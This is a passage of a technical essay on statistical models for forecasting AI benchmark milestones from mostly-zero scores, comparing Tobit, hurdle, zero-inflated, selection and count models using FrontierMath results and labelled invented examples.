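The model can turn a 16% chance of a first success at half a year into a 31% chance of a 10% score eighteen months later because it uses the same a, b and σ for both. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *A multiplier bootstrap score test for Tobit specification*, say the model's main advantage is that a single set of parameters explains both whether a value is above zero and how large it is. This appeals to forecasters with few successes because every zero helps to estimate how fast scores will climb later. But if one process determines when systems first score above zero and another determines how fast their scores then rise, the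 model will apply the slope of one to the other without justification.

FrontierMath Erdős could violate the assumption in either direction. If many systems fail mainly because they can't write a long proof in Lean, a system that can might resolve a dozen conjectures at once. In the illustration above, by contrast, the systems that score above zero at half a year average only 2.1%, because first successes tend to be small under the model.

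Alternatively, two of the conjectures may be much easier than the rest, in which case scores could stay near 2.9% for a long time. In repeated attempts, GPT-6 Astra reliably resolved its two official conjectures but never resolved most of the others, which is some evidence for this explanation over a steadily rising average.

Economists have also found data that don't fit this assumption. *Statistical Models for Zero Expenditures in Household Budgets* (1984) tested a generalised Tobit model on spending data for many kinds of goods. It consistently found evidence of too little censoring, meaning fewer zeros than the model predicts, even though households that buy a product but happened not to during the survey might be expected to add extra zeros. The paper offers no convincing explanation. So a forecaster shouldn't assume that any mismatch will take the form of too many zeros. A hurdle model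 treats whether a value is zero and how large it is otherwise as separate processes, but it has more parameters to estimate.

A probit regression, which uses only whether each score is above zero, provides a fairly simple check on the Tobit fit. It estimates the ratio b/σ, which is 2 a year in the illustration, but not b and σ separately. If a Tobit fit to the same data gives a very different ratio, the sizes of the positive scores imply a different ratio than their timing does. Amemiya credits Paul Ruud with the idea of turning this comparison into a formal test.

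### What a negative percentage means on a benchmark

A household's desired spending could conceivably be negative, for instance if it wants to sell its car, but a system can't solve −6% of a set of problems. It has some chance of solving each problem, and this chance can't be negative. If the chance is 1% for every conjecture, the system will score zero on only about half of its runs through FrontierMath Erdős. The Tobit model doesn't represent this kind of luck separately, so the error e has to cover both real differences between systems and the chance outcome of a single run.

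The plain Tobit model also ignores the number of problems, so it treats a zero out of 10 on First Proof exactly like a zero out of 68 on FrontierMath Erdős.

One repair is to put the latent trend on a logit scale and move the censoring point. The logit of a success rate p is log(p/(1 − p)). It can take any value from minus to plus infinity, so a straight line on this scale becomes an S-shaped curve between 0% and 100%. A score of zero out of n now means only that the latent score was below one problem in n:

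P(zero) = Φ((logit(1/n) − m)/σ)

The censoring point is −4.20 for a 68-problem test and −2.20 for a 10-problem test. If a system has a latent average of −3.5 (equivalent to 2.9%) and σ is 1, its chance of scoring zero is 0.24 on the 68-problem test and 0.90 on the 10-problem test. The model now correctly gives a zero on the shorter test much less weight.

Each row then has its own censoring limit, which is not a problem as long as the forecaster knows it. The Tobit command in the statistics software Stata accepts limits that vary between observations, according to its manual. Amemiya notes that the model generally cannot be estimated if the limits vary and are unknown.

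The choice of scale can matter more than anything else in the forecast. Suppose that one system scores 2 out of 68 and another scores 7 out of 68 a year later (the second result is invented). Three years after the first score, a straight line through the two percentages reaches 25%, while one through the two logits reaches 62%. Both lines fit a zero recorded a year before the first score, because the percentage line is then at −4.4% and the logit line is at 0.8%, which is less than one problem. Two low scores and some zeros aren't enough to tell which line is right. The S-shaped curves that Ho and colleagues fit across many benchmarks favour the logit line, but that evidence comes from other benchmarks.

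The logit version is still an approximation because it treats 2 out of 68 as an exact measurement of the system's latent score. A system with that success rate could easily have solved one conjecture or four. A model of the count itself accounts for this chance variation.

### Adding an upper limit

Scores also pile up at the top. A system that solves every problem might have solved harder ones too, so a perfect score is censored in the same way as a zero, but from above. Richard Rosett and Forrest Nelson extended the Tobit model to two limits in 1975. Choi (2026), in *Conformal Bayes for Two-Sided Censored Gaussian Regression Under Label Shift*, uses their likelihood for laboratory measurements that have a detection limit at each end. With a lower limit L and an upper limit U, the three kinds of term are

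- Φ((L − m)/σ) for a score at the lower limit
- (1/σ)·φ((y − m)/σ) for a score in between
- 1 − Φ((U − m)/σ) for a score at the upper limit

On the percentage-point scale, L is 0 and U is 100. On the logit scale with n problems, L is the logit of 1/n and U is the logit of 1 − 1/n. Version 2 of FrontierMath Tier 4 has 41 problems that count, so the limits are −3.69 and 3.69. Claude Fable 5's 88% corresponds to 36 of the 41, so it is an ordinary score between the limits. A system that solved all 41 would count as scoring somewhere above 97.6%.

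The upper limit flattens recorded progress just as the floor does. *Type I Tobit Bayesian Additive Regression Trees for Censored Outcome Regression* (O'Neill, 2022) gives the formula for the expected score with both limits. With a latent average of 95% and an error standard deviation of 10 points (again invented), the chance of a perfect score is 31% and the expected recorded score is 93%. At that point the recorded average rises only 69% as fast as the latent one. A forecaster whose model has no upper limit would read this as a slowdown in AI progress.

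Faulty problems need different treatment. The errors in version 1 of Tier 4 lowered every system's score, not only the highest ones, so it is better to rescale the scores first, as described earlier, and then set the limit U at 100% rather than 60%.

### Unequal spread

With a straight-line trend and enough data, ordinary least squares finds the right slope even if the errors aren't normal or are more spread out at some dates than at others. The Tobit model can get the slope wrong in either case, because it uses the assumed shape of the error distribution to estimate what lies below the floor.

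For example, suppose the latent average stays at −4%, but the spread doubles from 4 to 8 points because more developers have joined in and they use very different budgets. The chance of a positive score rises from 0.16 to 0.31. A Tobit model with σ fixed at 4 would fit this as a rise in the latent average from −4% to −2%, which has the same effect on the number of zeros, so a forecaster could mistake the wider spread for progress. The model would also give a 0.1% chance of a score of at least 10%, when the true chance is 4%.

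Benchmark scores almost certainly have unequal spread, if only because of luck in individual runs. With 68 problems, luck alone produces a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points for a system with a 3% success rate and 6 points for one with a 50% success rate. Converting the scores to logits only reverses the pattern, with a standard deviation of roughly 0.7 at the 3% rate and 0.24 at the 50% rate.

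Unequal spread can cause very large errors even in large samples. Amemiya describes calculations by Michael Hurd in which half of the data have one spread and half have another. In the worst case, the true mean was −1 and the estimate converged to −121. Hurd was studying the version of the model that discards the zeros. Keeping them constrains the fit, so this isn't a prediction for benchmark data, but it shows that the error need not shrink as the data grow.

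Correlation between successive errors is less of a worry. Developers build each system on the last one, so a system that beats the trend will often have a successor that beats it too. Peter Robinson proved that the Tobit estimates still converge to the true values as the sample grows, under quite general forms of such correlation. But the usual error bars are wrong, and the proof applies to samples far larger than a dozen systems.

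### Errors that are not normal

The shape of the distribution matters most for the events that a milestone forecaster cares about. A normal distribution and a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, can both have a mean of −4% and a standard deviation of 4 points. The chance of a positive score is then 16% under the normal and 12% under the Laplace, a difference too small to detect in a short record. The chance of a score of at least 10% is 0.02% under the normal and 0.35% under the Laplace, about fifteen times higher. A forecast of an early jump to 10% therefore depends mostly on the tail of a distribution that the forecaster has never seen.

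Goldberger calculated the bias for several non-normal distributions, again discarding the censored cases, and found that it was especially large for the Laplace distribution. Later work found that the bias is even larger when σ is unknown, as it always is here.

With plenty of data, the model can learn the shape of the errors. O'Neill's version replaces the straight line with a sum of regression trees and the single normal curve with a flexible mixture of normal curves. It predicts better in some simulations and real data sets with non-normal outcomes, but five or twelve benchmark scores are probably too few to fit such a flexible model.

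*Semiparametric rank-based regression models as robust alternatives to parametric mean-based counterparts* (Xu, Tu and colleagues, 2025) compares the Tobit model with a method that makes no assumption about the shape of the errors. When 60% of the simulated values were below the detection limit, one of the Tobit slopes was 6.4% too low on average, while the slopes from the other method were within 0.4% of the truth. However, the results table shows no variation between the Tobit estimates from different random data sets, which is implausible, so this comparison deserves little weight. Four of the five FrontierMath Erdős launch scores were zeros, which is also a higher share than any the paper simulated.

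### Using the median instead

The best-known alternative exploits a convenient property of the median, the middle value of a list. Changing every negative latent score to zero alters the average, but it doesn't change the order of the scores. If the middle score is positive, it stays where it was. If it is negative, it becomes zero. So if the errors have a median of zero, the median recorded score at any date is simply max(0, a + b·t), whatever their distribution. Powell (1984), in *Least Absolute Deviations Estimation for the Censored Regression Model*, turned this into an estimator that chooses a and b to minimise

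Σ |yᵢ − max(0, a + b·tᵢ)|

The estimates converge to the true values even when the errors have unequal spread, and they do so under a wide range of error distributions. For this reason, economists came to see the method as a desirable alternative to maximum likelihood, as Chen and Khan note in *Estimating censored regression models in the presence of nonparametric multiplicative heteroskedasticity*.

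This method can estimate the slope only from dates when the median score is above zero. On FrontierMath Erdős, the median score at launch was zero, so we can conclude only that the line was at or below zero on that date.

The invented data set shows the same weakness. Any line with a slope of at least 0.5 points a quarter can achieve the best possible fit if placed suitably, and these lines reach 10% anywhere from quarter 5 to quarter 21. The Tobit answer of 6.4 was far more precise only because the model assumes normal errors with equal spread. Powell's *Two-Step Quantile Estimation for the Censored Regression Model* reduces the method's small-sample bias by first estimating where the line is positive and then estimating the coefficients, but it can't supply positive medians where there are none.

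### Testing the assumptions

Several tests of the Tobit model compare two estimates of the same quantity, one that is reliable only if the model is right and another that doesn't depend on it. In the simplest case, with no trend, Forrest Nelson compared the share of positive values that the fitted model implies with the share in the data. A large gap is evidence against the model. Nelson's simulations with unequal spread gave results that Amemiya calls satisfactory but not especially encouraging. Amemiya prefers to compare the Tobit estimates with Powell's.

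The newest test, from Li and colleagues in October 2026, uses residuals. For a positive score, the residual is the gap between the score and the line. For a zero, it is the average error of a system known to be below the floor, the same quantity that gave the −9.5 in the earlier example. If the model is right, these residuals average zero at every level of the fitted line. The test sorts the systems by their fitted latent scores, adds up the residuals in that order, and finds the running total's largest distance from zero. It then repeats the calculation with random weights on the data to estimate how large that distance would be by chance, allowing for the error in the estimates of a and b.

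Li and colleagues caution that a model can pass their test despite errors that are unrelated to the fitted line. For example, if one developer's systems were always better than their dates suggested and another's were always worse, the differences might cancel out at every point along the line. The theory behind the test also assumes a large sample, and almost any model would pass on a record with only one or two successes.

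### Several developers, some with only zeros

So far every system has shared one trend. A panel Tobit model follows many units over time and lets each have its own level. Liu, Moon and Schorfheide (2022), in *Forecasting with a Panel Tobit Model*, use one to forecast the share of loans that small American banks write off as uncollectable. This is closer to the benchmark problem than it sounds, since each bank has a short record and most of the entries are zeros. For bank i in quarter t, the latent write-off rate is

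y*ᵢₜ = λᵢ + ρ·y*ᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + β·xᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + eᵢₜ

Here λᵢ is the bank's own level, ρ measures how much of the previous quarter's latent rate carries over, x stands for local house prices and unemployment, and σᵢ is the spread of the bank's errors. Ten quarters are too few to estimate λᵢ and σᵢ separately for each bank, so the model estimates their distribution across all the banks and uses it as a prior for each one.

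Liu and colleagues fitted the model to data up to the end of 2009 and forecast the next quarter for 2,576 banks with home loans and 561 with credit card loans. The table gives the average log of the probability, or probability density, that each forecast assigned to the actual outcome, so higher scores are better. This is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters do best on average by stating the probabilities they actually believe.

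| Model | Home loans | Credit cards |
|---|---|---|
| Tobit, own level and own spread for each bank | −0.52 | −1.92 |
| Tobit, own level but one shared spread | −0.75 | −2.51 |
| Tobit, one level and one spread for all banks | −0.83 | −2.64 |
| Linear model that ignores censoring in the fit | −1.59 | −3.01 |

For home loans, where 76% of the entries were zeros, most of the improvement came from treating the zeros as censored. For credit cards, with 43% zeros, it came mainly from letting the spread differ between banks. Separate spreads also generally helped across the 111 data sets tested. This is good evidence that unequal spread matters for forecasts as well as estimates, though it comes from banking, not AI.

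Ignoring the differences between units can also distort the estimate of ρ. In simulated data with a true ρ of 0.8, the model with one level for all units gave an average estimate of about 1.05. A latent score with ρ above 1 grows without limit instead of settling down, so a long-range forecast from that fit would be far off.

Each forecast puts some probability on a score of exactly zero and spreads the rest over positive scores. A 90% prediction set can therefore be zero alone, or zero together with a separate interval. In the earlier illustration with b = 8, the set at two years contains zero and every score from 1.8% to 14.2%, but not the scores between zero and 1.8%.

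In the home loan data, 61% of the banks had no write-offs, as did 22% of those in the credit card data. For these banks, the data show only that the level must be low enough to explain the zeros, not how low it is. The estimate therefore comes mainly from the prior and is nearly the same for every bank with only zeros. This works tolerably well when about 1,000 other banks with home loans have had at least one write-off and can inform the prior.

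In the FrontierMath Erdős launch table, both of Anthropic's systems scored zero, so a panel Tobit model would have to take Anthropic's level almost entirely from the prior. The only other developer is OpenAI, with two zeros and one positive score. One other developer is not enough to estimate how developers vary, so the forecaster would in effect be choosing Anthropic's level by hand.

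## Hurdle models: separating the first success from its size

A Tobit model uses one trend to describe both when systems first score above zero and how fast their scores rise afterwards. Cragg (1971), in *Some Statistical Models for Limited Dependent Variables*, proposed models that drop this restriction. The application was again spending on durable goods. Cragg observes that most consumers probably buy nothing in a given period, although the amount that buyers spend can vary by small increments. Whether a family buys a car may well depend on different things from how expensive a car it chooses.

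The hurdle model that grew out of this work has two parts. The first gives the probability π that the outcome is above zero, and the second gives the distribution g of its size when it is. On a benchmark, π is the chance that a system solves at least one problem, and g describes the scores of the systems that do. For a system released at time t, the version closest to the Tobit model uses

π = Φ(α₀ + α₁·t)

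g(y) = (1/σ)·φ((y − m)/σ) / Φ(m/σ), with m = a + b·t

The first equation is a probit regression. The second is a normal density restricted to positive values and divided by Φ(m/σ) so that it integrates to 1. The forecaster can replace g with any other distribution over positive numbers.

### How the likelihood splits

A zero contributes 1 − π to the likelihood, and a positive score y contributes π·g(y). Collecting the terms gives

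L = [∏ over zeros (1 − πᵢ) × ∏ over positive scores πᵢ] × [∏ over positive scores g(yᵢ)]

The first bracket contains only α₀ and α₁, and the second contains only a, b and σ, so the forecaster can fit a yes-or-no model to all the rows and a separate size model to the positive rows. For the FrontierMath Erdős launch results, the yes-or-no model has five rows and the size model has one, GPT-6 Astra's 2.9%. One score isn't enough to estimate how much sizes vary or whether they are rising.

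The chance of reaching a threshold c above zero is then a product of two probabilities:

P(Y ≥ c) = P(Y > 0) × P(Y ≥ c | Y > 0)

This follows from the definition of conditional probability, since a score of at least c is also above zero. It holds whether or not the two parts are independent.

A forecaster who is unsure of both parts of a hurdle model can unintentionally assume they are independent by multiplying their averages. Suppose two futures are equally likely. In the first, a system has a 0.9 chance of a positive score, and a positive score has a 0.3 chance of reaching 10%. In the second, these chances are 0.3 and 0.02. The correct forecast is the average of the two products, 0.14, but the product of the averages is 0.10.

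The two parts of a hurdle model are often correlated. *Comparing Tobit and Two-Part Hurdle Models for Semi-Continuous Longitudinal Data* fits a hurdle model to the share of blood cells that carry a chromosomal alteration. People with a high share when the alteration was present were also more likely to have it. The correlation between these two tendencies was 0.93 for loss of the Y chromosome and 0.71 for loss of the X. Similarly, an AI developer whose systems score above zero more often probably also gets higher scores when they do.

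Bokelmann and Lessmann (2023), in *Predictive Modeling for Limited Distributed Targets*, show that two-part models can help with forecasting because at least one part of the outcome is often easier to predict than the whole. But they warn that the product of two good predictions can be too high, too low or too spread out, since neither part was fitted to the outcome itself. They propose checking the combined prediction and rescaling it, which takes more outcomes than a sparse benchmark provides.

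### The same first success, a different forecast

To see how much the choice of model matters, we can give a hurdle model the same chance of a positive score at every date as in the earlier Tobit illustration (a = −8, b = 8 points a year, σ = 4). In the hurdle model, the size of a positive score follows a lognormal distribution (its logarithm is normally distributed). Its median is 3 points and the standard deviation of its logarithm is 0.8, and neither changes over time. All these values are invented.

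A positive score reaches 10 points with probability 1 − Φ(ln(10/3)/0.8), or 0.066. The last column is this probability multiplied by the chance of a positive score.

| Years from start | Chance of scoring above 0, both models | Chance of at least 10%, Tobit | Chance of at least 10%, hurdle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.0002 | 0.011 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.006 | 0.033 |
| 1.5 | 0.84 | 0.07 | 0.056 |
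| 2 | 0.98 | 0.31 | 0.065 |
| 3 | over 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.066 |

No record of zeros and non-zeros could distinguish the Tobit model from the hurdle model. Their forecasts for the 10% milestone are also nearly equal at 1.5 years. At two years, however, the Tobit forecast is almost five times the hurdle forecast, and at three years the milestone is nearly certain under the Tobit model but has only about a 1 in 15 chance under the hurdle model. The hurdle forecast can never exceed 0.066 here, because that is the probability of reaching the milestone even when a positive score is guaranteed.

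The hurdle model sometimes gives a higher probability than the Tobit model. At half a year, it makes a 10% score about 45 times as likely. Its lognormal distribution makes a large first score quite possible, but under the Tobit model a system would have to be 3.5 standard deviations above its trend to score that high.

The later gap comes from the trend in size. A Tobit model uses the yes-or-no record to estimate how fast the latent average rises relative to the spread, which in this example is 2 spreads a year. The positive scores help to estimate the spread, which is 4 points. Multiplying the two gives growth of 8 points a year. Much of that growth rate therefore comes from the zeros, and the model can produce one even if every success came on the same day.

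A hurdle model must estimate the growth in size from the successes alone. If the median positive score doubled from 3 points at one year to 6 points at two years, the hurdle forecast at two years would be 0.26, close to the Tobit figure. But a few successes provide very little evidence about whether the median is doubling. With two successes a year apart and a known log standard deviation of 0.8, the 95% interval for the yearly growth factor runs from about a ninth of the estimate to nine times the estimate. With twenty successes spread evenly over a year, the interval would still run from about a third of the estimate to three times the estimate.

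"No trend in size" is therefore also an assumption, and for AI it is probably too pessimistic over long periods. On FrontierMath Tier 4, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 31% in January 2026 and Claude Fable 5 scored 88% later in the year, although part of the rise came from correcting faulty problems. The no-trend assumption is most useful for producing a low-end forecast to compare with the Tobit forecast, which assumes that the growth rate can be inferred from the zeros.

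The shape of the size distribution also matters. With the median still at 3 points, a log standard deviation of 0.6 lowers the chance that a positive score reaches 10 points to 0.022, and one of 1.0 raises it to 0.114. Souto, Wang and Shuryak (2026), in *Bayesian Causal Forests for Zero-Inflated Continuous Outcomes*, describe a related problem with estimating the mean. A lognormal distribution's mean is its median multiplied by exp(σ²/2), where σ is the log standard deviation, and using this multiplier biases the estimate when the sizes aren't lognormal.

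Souto and colleagues instead use Naihua Duan's method, which calculates the multiplier from the residuals in the data. A milestone forecaster could similarly calculate the share of past residuals that would carry the current median beyond 10 points. With five successes, though, that share can only be 0%, 20%, 40% and so on. Even the smallest and sparsest simulations by Souto and colleagues had about 15 positive values, from 100 observations with 85% zeros.

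### A hurdle for counts

Another flaw of the lognormal distribution is that it puts about 19% of positive scores on this benchmark below 1.47%, which is the score for a single conjecture and therefore the lowest possible positive score.

John Mullahy's 1986 hurdle model avoids this by working with counts. topmodels' *Zero-augmented models*, part of the documentation for a package in the statistical language R, gives its general form. If f(k) is the probability of k successes under an ordinary count distribution, then

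P(N = 0) = 1 − π

P(N = k) = π·f(k) / (1 − f(0)), for k = 1, 2, 3, …

Dividing by 1 − f(0) excludes the zeros that f would have produced, so π alone determines how common zeros are. As in Cragg's model, the two parts can be fitted separately.

A common choice for f is the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare, independent events. If its mean is 2, the median positive count is 2 out of 68, or 2.9%, about the same as in the lognormal example. The 10% milestone requires seven conjectures, and the probability that a positive count is at least seven is 0.005, compared with 0.066 under the lognormal. Matching the typical first score therefore does not settle the milestone forecast.

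Capponi and Qu (2025), in *Handling Sparse Non-negative Data in Finance*, describe a simple hurdle model that adds one parameter, β, to the Poisson model. If μ is the Poisson mean, the probability of a zero changes from exp(−μ) to exp(−β·μ), while the relative frequencies of the positive counts stay the same. The model is an ordinary Poisson when β = 1 and has extra zeros when β is below 1.

They also show that this version is equivalent to drawing a count from a Poisson distribution and then changing some of the positive counts to zero. With μ = 2 and β = 0.5, the second step changes 27% of the positive counts to zero, which raises the chance of a zero from 14% to 37%.

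On FrontierMath Erdős, the second step could represent a system that finds correct arguments but can't write any of them in Lean. This interpretation works only if the failure affects all of a system's arguments together. If each argument independently had a 50% chance of failing at the Lean stage, the number of verified proofs would still follow a Poisson distribution, with half the mean, which would account for the extra zeros without a hurdle.

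### What a zero means in each model

In a hurdle model, every zero means that the system did not clear some first barrier, and any system that clears it scores at least one. The model requires no assumption about how far below the barrier a system was. Lean is plausibly such a barrier. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that an argument may rely on standard results missing from Lean's mathematical library, and that rebuilding them can take more work than the argument itself.

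A zero-inflated model has two kinds of zero. Some come from cases where success was impossible, and the rest are bad luck. Mullahy's 1986 paper also contains an early version of this model, and Diane Lambert developed it in 1992. Here it is natural to give each row to a problem instead of a system. If a problem is unsolvable with probability q, and each attempt at a solvable one succeeds independently with probability p, then

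P(no success in k attempts) = q + (1 − q)(1 − p)^k

FrontierMath: Open Problems, a sister benchmark of 50 unsolved problems, fits this description well. Systems have to find a mathematical object that a program can check, and for some problems no such object may exist. Adamczewski and Bloom report that the benchmark's creators estimate 10–40% of the problems are unsolvable.

Suppose that 25% of the problems are unsolvable. If each attempt at a solvable problem has a 20% chance of success, five failures in a row raise the probability that a problem is unsolvable from 25% to 50%. If the chance per attempt is only 5%, the same five failures raise it to 30%. We therefore can't tell from the zeros alone whether many problems are unsolvable or many are just very hard.

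FrontierMath Erdős should have few unsolvable problems, since a system can resolve a false conjecture by proving its negation. Only a conjecture that can be neither proved nor disproved from Lean's axioms would be unsolvable. In the early record, GPT-6 Astra completed 172 attempts at 56 conjectures that it never resolved. Someone fitting a zero-inflated model might have wrongly concluded that many of these were impossible, although a uniform 1% chance of success per attempt would produce 172 failures about 18% of the time.

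By 29 October 2026, the web page for Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark listed 17 solved conjectures, 12 more than the five GPT-6 Astra had resolved across all its attempts by launch. Only seven of the conjectures that GPT-6 Astra had failed to resolve are outside the group of 56, so at least five of those 12 belong to the group and were solvable.

A good fit doesn't show which kind of zero is present. The topmodels documentation compares hurdle and zero-inflated models on a 1987–88 survey of 4,406 Americans, where 683 people had not visited a doctor's office. An ordinary Poisson model predicts only 46. The hurdle model predicts 683, because its first part always reproduces the observed number, and the zero-inflated model predicts 712. Their log-likelihoods are −12,153 and −12,155, so the two fit almost equally well even with 4,406 observations. The documentation slightly favors the hurdle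 model because it is easier to interpret.

A selection model treats an apparent zero as a missing value. James Heckman's 1979 version has one equation for the outcome and another for whether that outcome is observed, with correlated errors. The closest benchmark case is a developer that tests a system privately and publishes the result only if it is impressive. Recording an unpublished result as zero would be wrong, because the system may have scored well above zero.

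If m is the average latent score, ρ is the correlation between the two errors and Φ(z) is the chance of publication, the average published score is

m + ρ·σ·λ(z)

with λ the same function as in the bias formula for positive scores. Suppose the average is 4%, the spread is 4 points, the correlation is 0.8 and developers publish 30% of results. The average published score is then about 7.7%, almost twice the true average. To estimate ρ reliably, the forecaster needs something that affects publication but not the score, such as a company's disclosure policy. Without it, the estimate depends almost entirely on the assumption of normal errors.

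When OpenAI announced solutions to ten open problems in August 2026, it didn't say how many others it had tried and failed to solve. For the October release, it gave the number of problems attempted, so an overall success rate can include the failures. The blogger thezvi (2026) adds in *New Math from OpenAI* that the solutions came mostly from a single prompt and took an average of three hours' worth of computation each.

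Whether to use Heckman's correction depends on what is being forecast. Bokelmann and Lessmann find no theoretical justification for using it to predict an observed outcome. The second part of a two-part model is meant to describe outcomes among the positive cases, which is what a regression on those cases estimates. By the same reasoning, someone forecasting the next score that a developer chooses to announce can use announced scores directly, but someone forecasting an official Epoch AI run, which will be published whatever the result, needs to allow for developers' selection of which scores to announce.

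### Testing whether the Tobit restriction holds

Cragg's model with a truncated normal curve contains the Tobit model as a special case. The two are identical if

α₀ = a/σ and α₁ = b/σ

In the invented example this means α₀ = −2 and α₁ = 2. The first part then becomes π = Φ(m/σ), which cancels the division by Φ(m/σ) in the second part and leaves the Tobit likelihood. No parameter values reduce the lognormal hurdle to the Tobit model.

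A likelihood-ratio test checks the restriction. The forecaster fits the probit model, the truncated normal model and the Tobit model, and calculates

2 × (ln L_probit + ln L_size − ln L_Tobit)

If the restriction is true and the sample is large, this statistic follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, because Cragg's model has five parameters and the Tobit model has three. A value above 5.99 rejects the Tobit model at the 5% level. The count version has a similar test. If both parts use the same predictors and count distribution, equal coefficients mean no hurdle is needed.

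With only a few successes, the test rarely gives a clear answer. For example, the twelve invented results from the straight-line example could keep their seven zeros but have different positive scores: 2% in quarter 2, 8% in quarter 3, 1% in quarter 4, and 3% and 5% in quarter 5. The positive scores no longer trend upward, so the Tobit model should fit poorly.

The statistic is about 1.2, well below the 5.99 needed to reject the Tobit model. The Tobit fit, which still has a slope of 2 points a quarter, gives a system released in quarter 9 about a two in three chance of scoring at least 10%, while the unrestricted fit gives it a chance of about 1.5%. If the same pattern repeated, it would take just over 60 results, about 26 of them successes, for the test to reject the Tobit model.

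The forecaster can't calculate the statistic for testing the Tobit model on the FrontierMath Erdős launch record. The record has only one positive score, and a truncated normal curve centred on that score can be made as narrow as we like, so its likelihood has no maximum. Failing to reject the Tobit model on a record like this should not count as support for it. The forecaster has to choose between the models on other grounds or report both forecasts.

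### How the two models compare on simulated data

*Comparing Tobit and Two-Part Hurdle Models for Semi-Continuous Longitudinal Data* uses much larger simulated data sets. It simulates 1,000 data sets for each scenario, each with 1,000 people measured at five visits. The table gives the average estimate of how fast the outcome rises over time.

| How the data arose | True time effect | Hurdle estimate | Tobit estimate |
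|---|---|---|---|
| Hurdle model that satisfies the Tobit restriction | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Separate process adds extra zeros | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.35 |
| Time affects size but not the chance of a positive value | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Tobit model | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

A Tobit model can overstate or understate the effect of time. With extra zeros, it overstated the effect by 35%. It also estimated a residual spread of 1.46 when the true value was 0.60, because a single normal curve had to be wide enough to cover all the zeros. When time had no effect on the chance of a positive value, the model understated growth by 28%, because it averaged the flat trend in that chance with the rising trend in size.

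The hurdle model's flexibility seems to have reduced its precision only slightly. On the Tobit data, the figure in brackets beside its time effect was 0.029, against 0.025 for the Tobit model. The paper labels these figures as mean squared errors, but they can't be. The Tobit estimate of 1.35 is off by 0.35, so its mean squared error must be at least 0.12, but the table lists 0.081. The bracketed figures may be standard errors, in which case the hurdle estimate was about 16% less precise.

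The paper advises against using a Tobit model without also fitting a hurdle model as a check, because nobody can observe the latent scores below the floor. That is equally true of benchmarks, so the advice applies to them too. The hurdle model's accuracy is much less likely to carry over. The model was fitted to 5,000 observations, and the paper warns that hurdle estimates may be unstable in sparse data, where a Tobit model "may be the only alternative." The paper's example of sparse data is a shortage of zeros, whereas benchmarks have a shortage of successes, which is worse for the part of the model that determines the 10% forecast.

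Some evidence also favours the Tobit approach. O'Neill's flexible Tobit trees predicted better than simple machine-learning hurdle models, both in simulations and on real data. The simulated outcomes really were censored, which gives any Tobit method an advantage. The real-data results are therefore more relevant, although none of those data were AI scores.

### A forecasting test with spare parts

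Monthly demand for spare parts, like a sparse benchmark record, is mostly zeros. Chin, Cheng and Gunawan (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Service*, tested a hurdle model on monthly data from a company that supplies parts for equipment fleets, and 70% of the figures were zero. They started from Chronos-2, a pretrained forecasting model that rescales each series around its average. With so many zeros, the average is far below a typical order, and the forecasts came out too low.

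They tried two fixes. The simpler one, re-centring, rescaled each series around the average of its non-zero months. The other, a hurdle model, used the whole history to estimate the chance of any demand, took the size of demand from the re-centred model, and multiplied the two. The table compares the results for 4,558 parts. Service is the share of months with demand in which the stock met that demand in full.

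| Method | Forecast error (lower is better) | Average forecast over six months | Service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Chronos-2 | 0.834 | 6.5 | 0.778 |
| Re-centring | 0.955 | 8.9 | 0.924 |
| Hurdle, expected demand | 0.926 | 5.4 | 0.791 |
| Hurdle, high estimate of size | 2.198 | 18.2 | 0.881 |

The hurdle model achieved a much lower service level than re-centring, despite a slightly lower forecast error. Chin and colleagues caution that the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the hurdle structure, because the methods also differ in their average forecasts. Re-centring raised the average forecast and the hurdle model lowered it, and a company that expects more demand keeps more stock. When Chin and colleagues compared stocking rules at the same service level of 0.85, a rule based on the hurdle model's full distribution still needed about 1.6 times as much inventory as re-centring.

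This ranking shouldn't be applied to AI milestones. A service measure rewards forecasts that are too high, since spare stock prevents shortages, whereas a proper scoring rule penalises milestone probabilities that are too high as well as those that are too low. The company also had 81 months of history for thousands of parts, many with repeated orders.

One of the hurdle model's failures carries over because it follows from arithmetic. The stocking rule ordered enough stock to cover demand with a chosen probability, such as 70%. If a part has more than a 70% chance of no demand, the smallest stock that meets this target is zero, which happened for 60.8% of the parts.

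A benchmark forecast given as a single percentile has the same weakness. In the invented example at half a year, the chance of a zero is 84%, so the median and the 80th percentile are both zero. The 90th percentile is 2.3%. A reader can't work out the 1.1% chance of reaching 10% from any of these percentiles, so the forecaster should report that probability too, along with the two probabilities used to calculate it.

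## Counting solved problems and timing the first success

Tobit and hurdle models both describe the score, which combines the results of attempts at individual problems. Count and waiting-time models use those results directly, so they can account for the number of problems, the number of attempts at each one, and the dates of the successes.

### Distributions for the number solved

The simplest model of a count is the binomial distribution, which gives the chance of solving k problems out of n as

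P(N = k) = C(n, k)·p^k·(1 − p)^(n − k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k problems from n. It assumes that a system has the same chance p on every problem, and that success on one problem doesn't change its chance on the next.

The beta-binomial distribution instead treats p as a random draw from a beta distribution, which covers the range from 0 to 1 and whose shape is set by two parameters, a and b. All the trials in a group share one draw of p, so their results are correlated. The forecaster has to decide what counts as a group. It could be one system's attempts at all the problems, since some systems are better than others, or all the attempts at one problem, since some problems are easier.

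The Poisson distribution models the number of successes in a period with a single parameter, the mean μ, which is convenient when nobody knows how many problems people tried. It assumes that successes arrive independently at a steady average rate. If they come in clusters, the variance is larger than the mean, and the usual alternative is the negative binomial distribution, which lets the underlying rate vary from period to period.

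| Model | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Binomial | np | np(1 − p) |
| Beta-binomial, with p = a/(a + b) and ρ = 1/(a + b + 1) | np | np(1 − p)·[1 + (n − 1)ρ] |
| Poisson | μ | μ |
| Negative binomial | μ | μ + μ²/k |

Here ρ is the correlation between two trials in the same group, and a smaller k means more clustering. Even a weak correlation matters with 68 problems. Suppose systems solve 3% of the conjectures on average, but their success rates differ enough to make ρ equal to 0.05 (an invented value). A new system then has a 41% chance of solving none, compared with 13% under the binomial, and about an 8% chance of solving at least 10% of them, compared with 0.4%.

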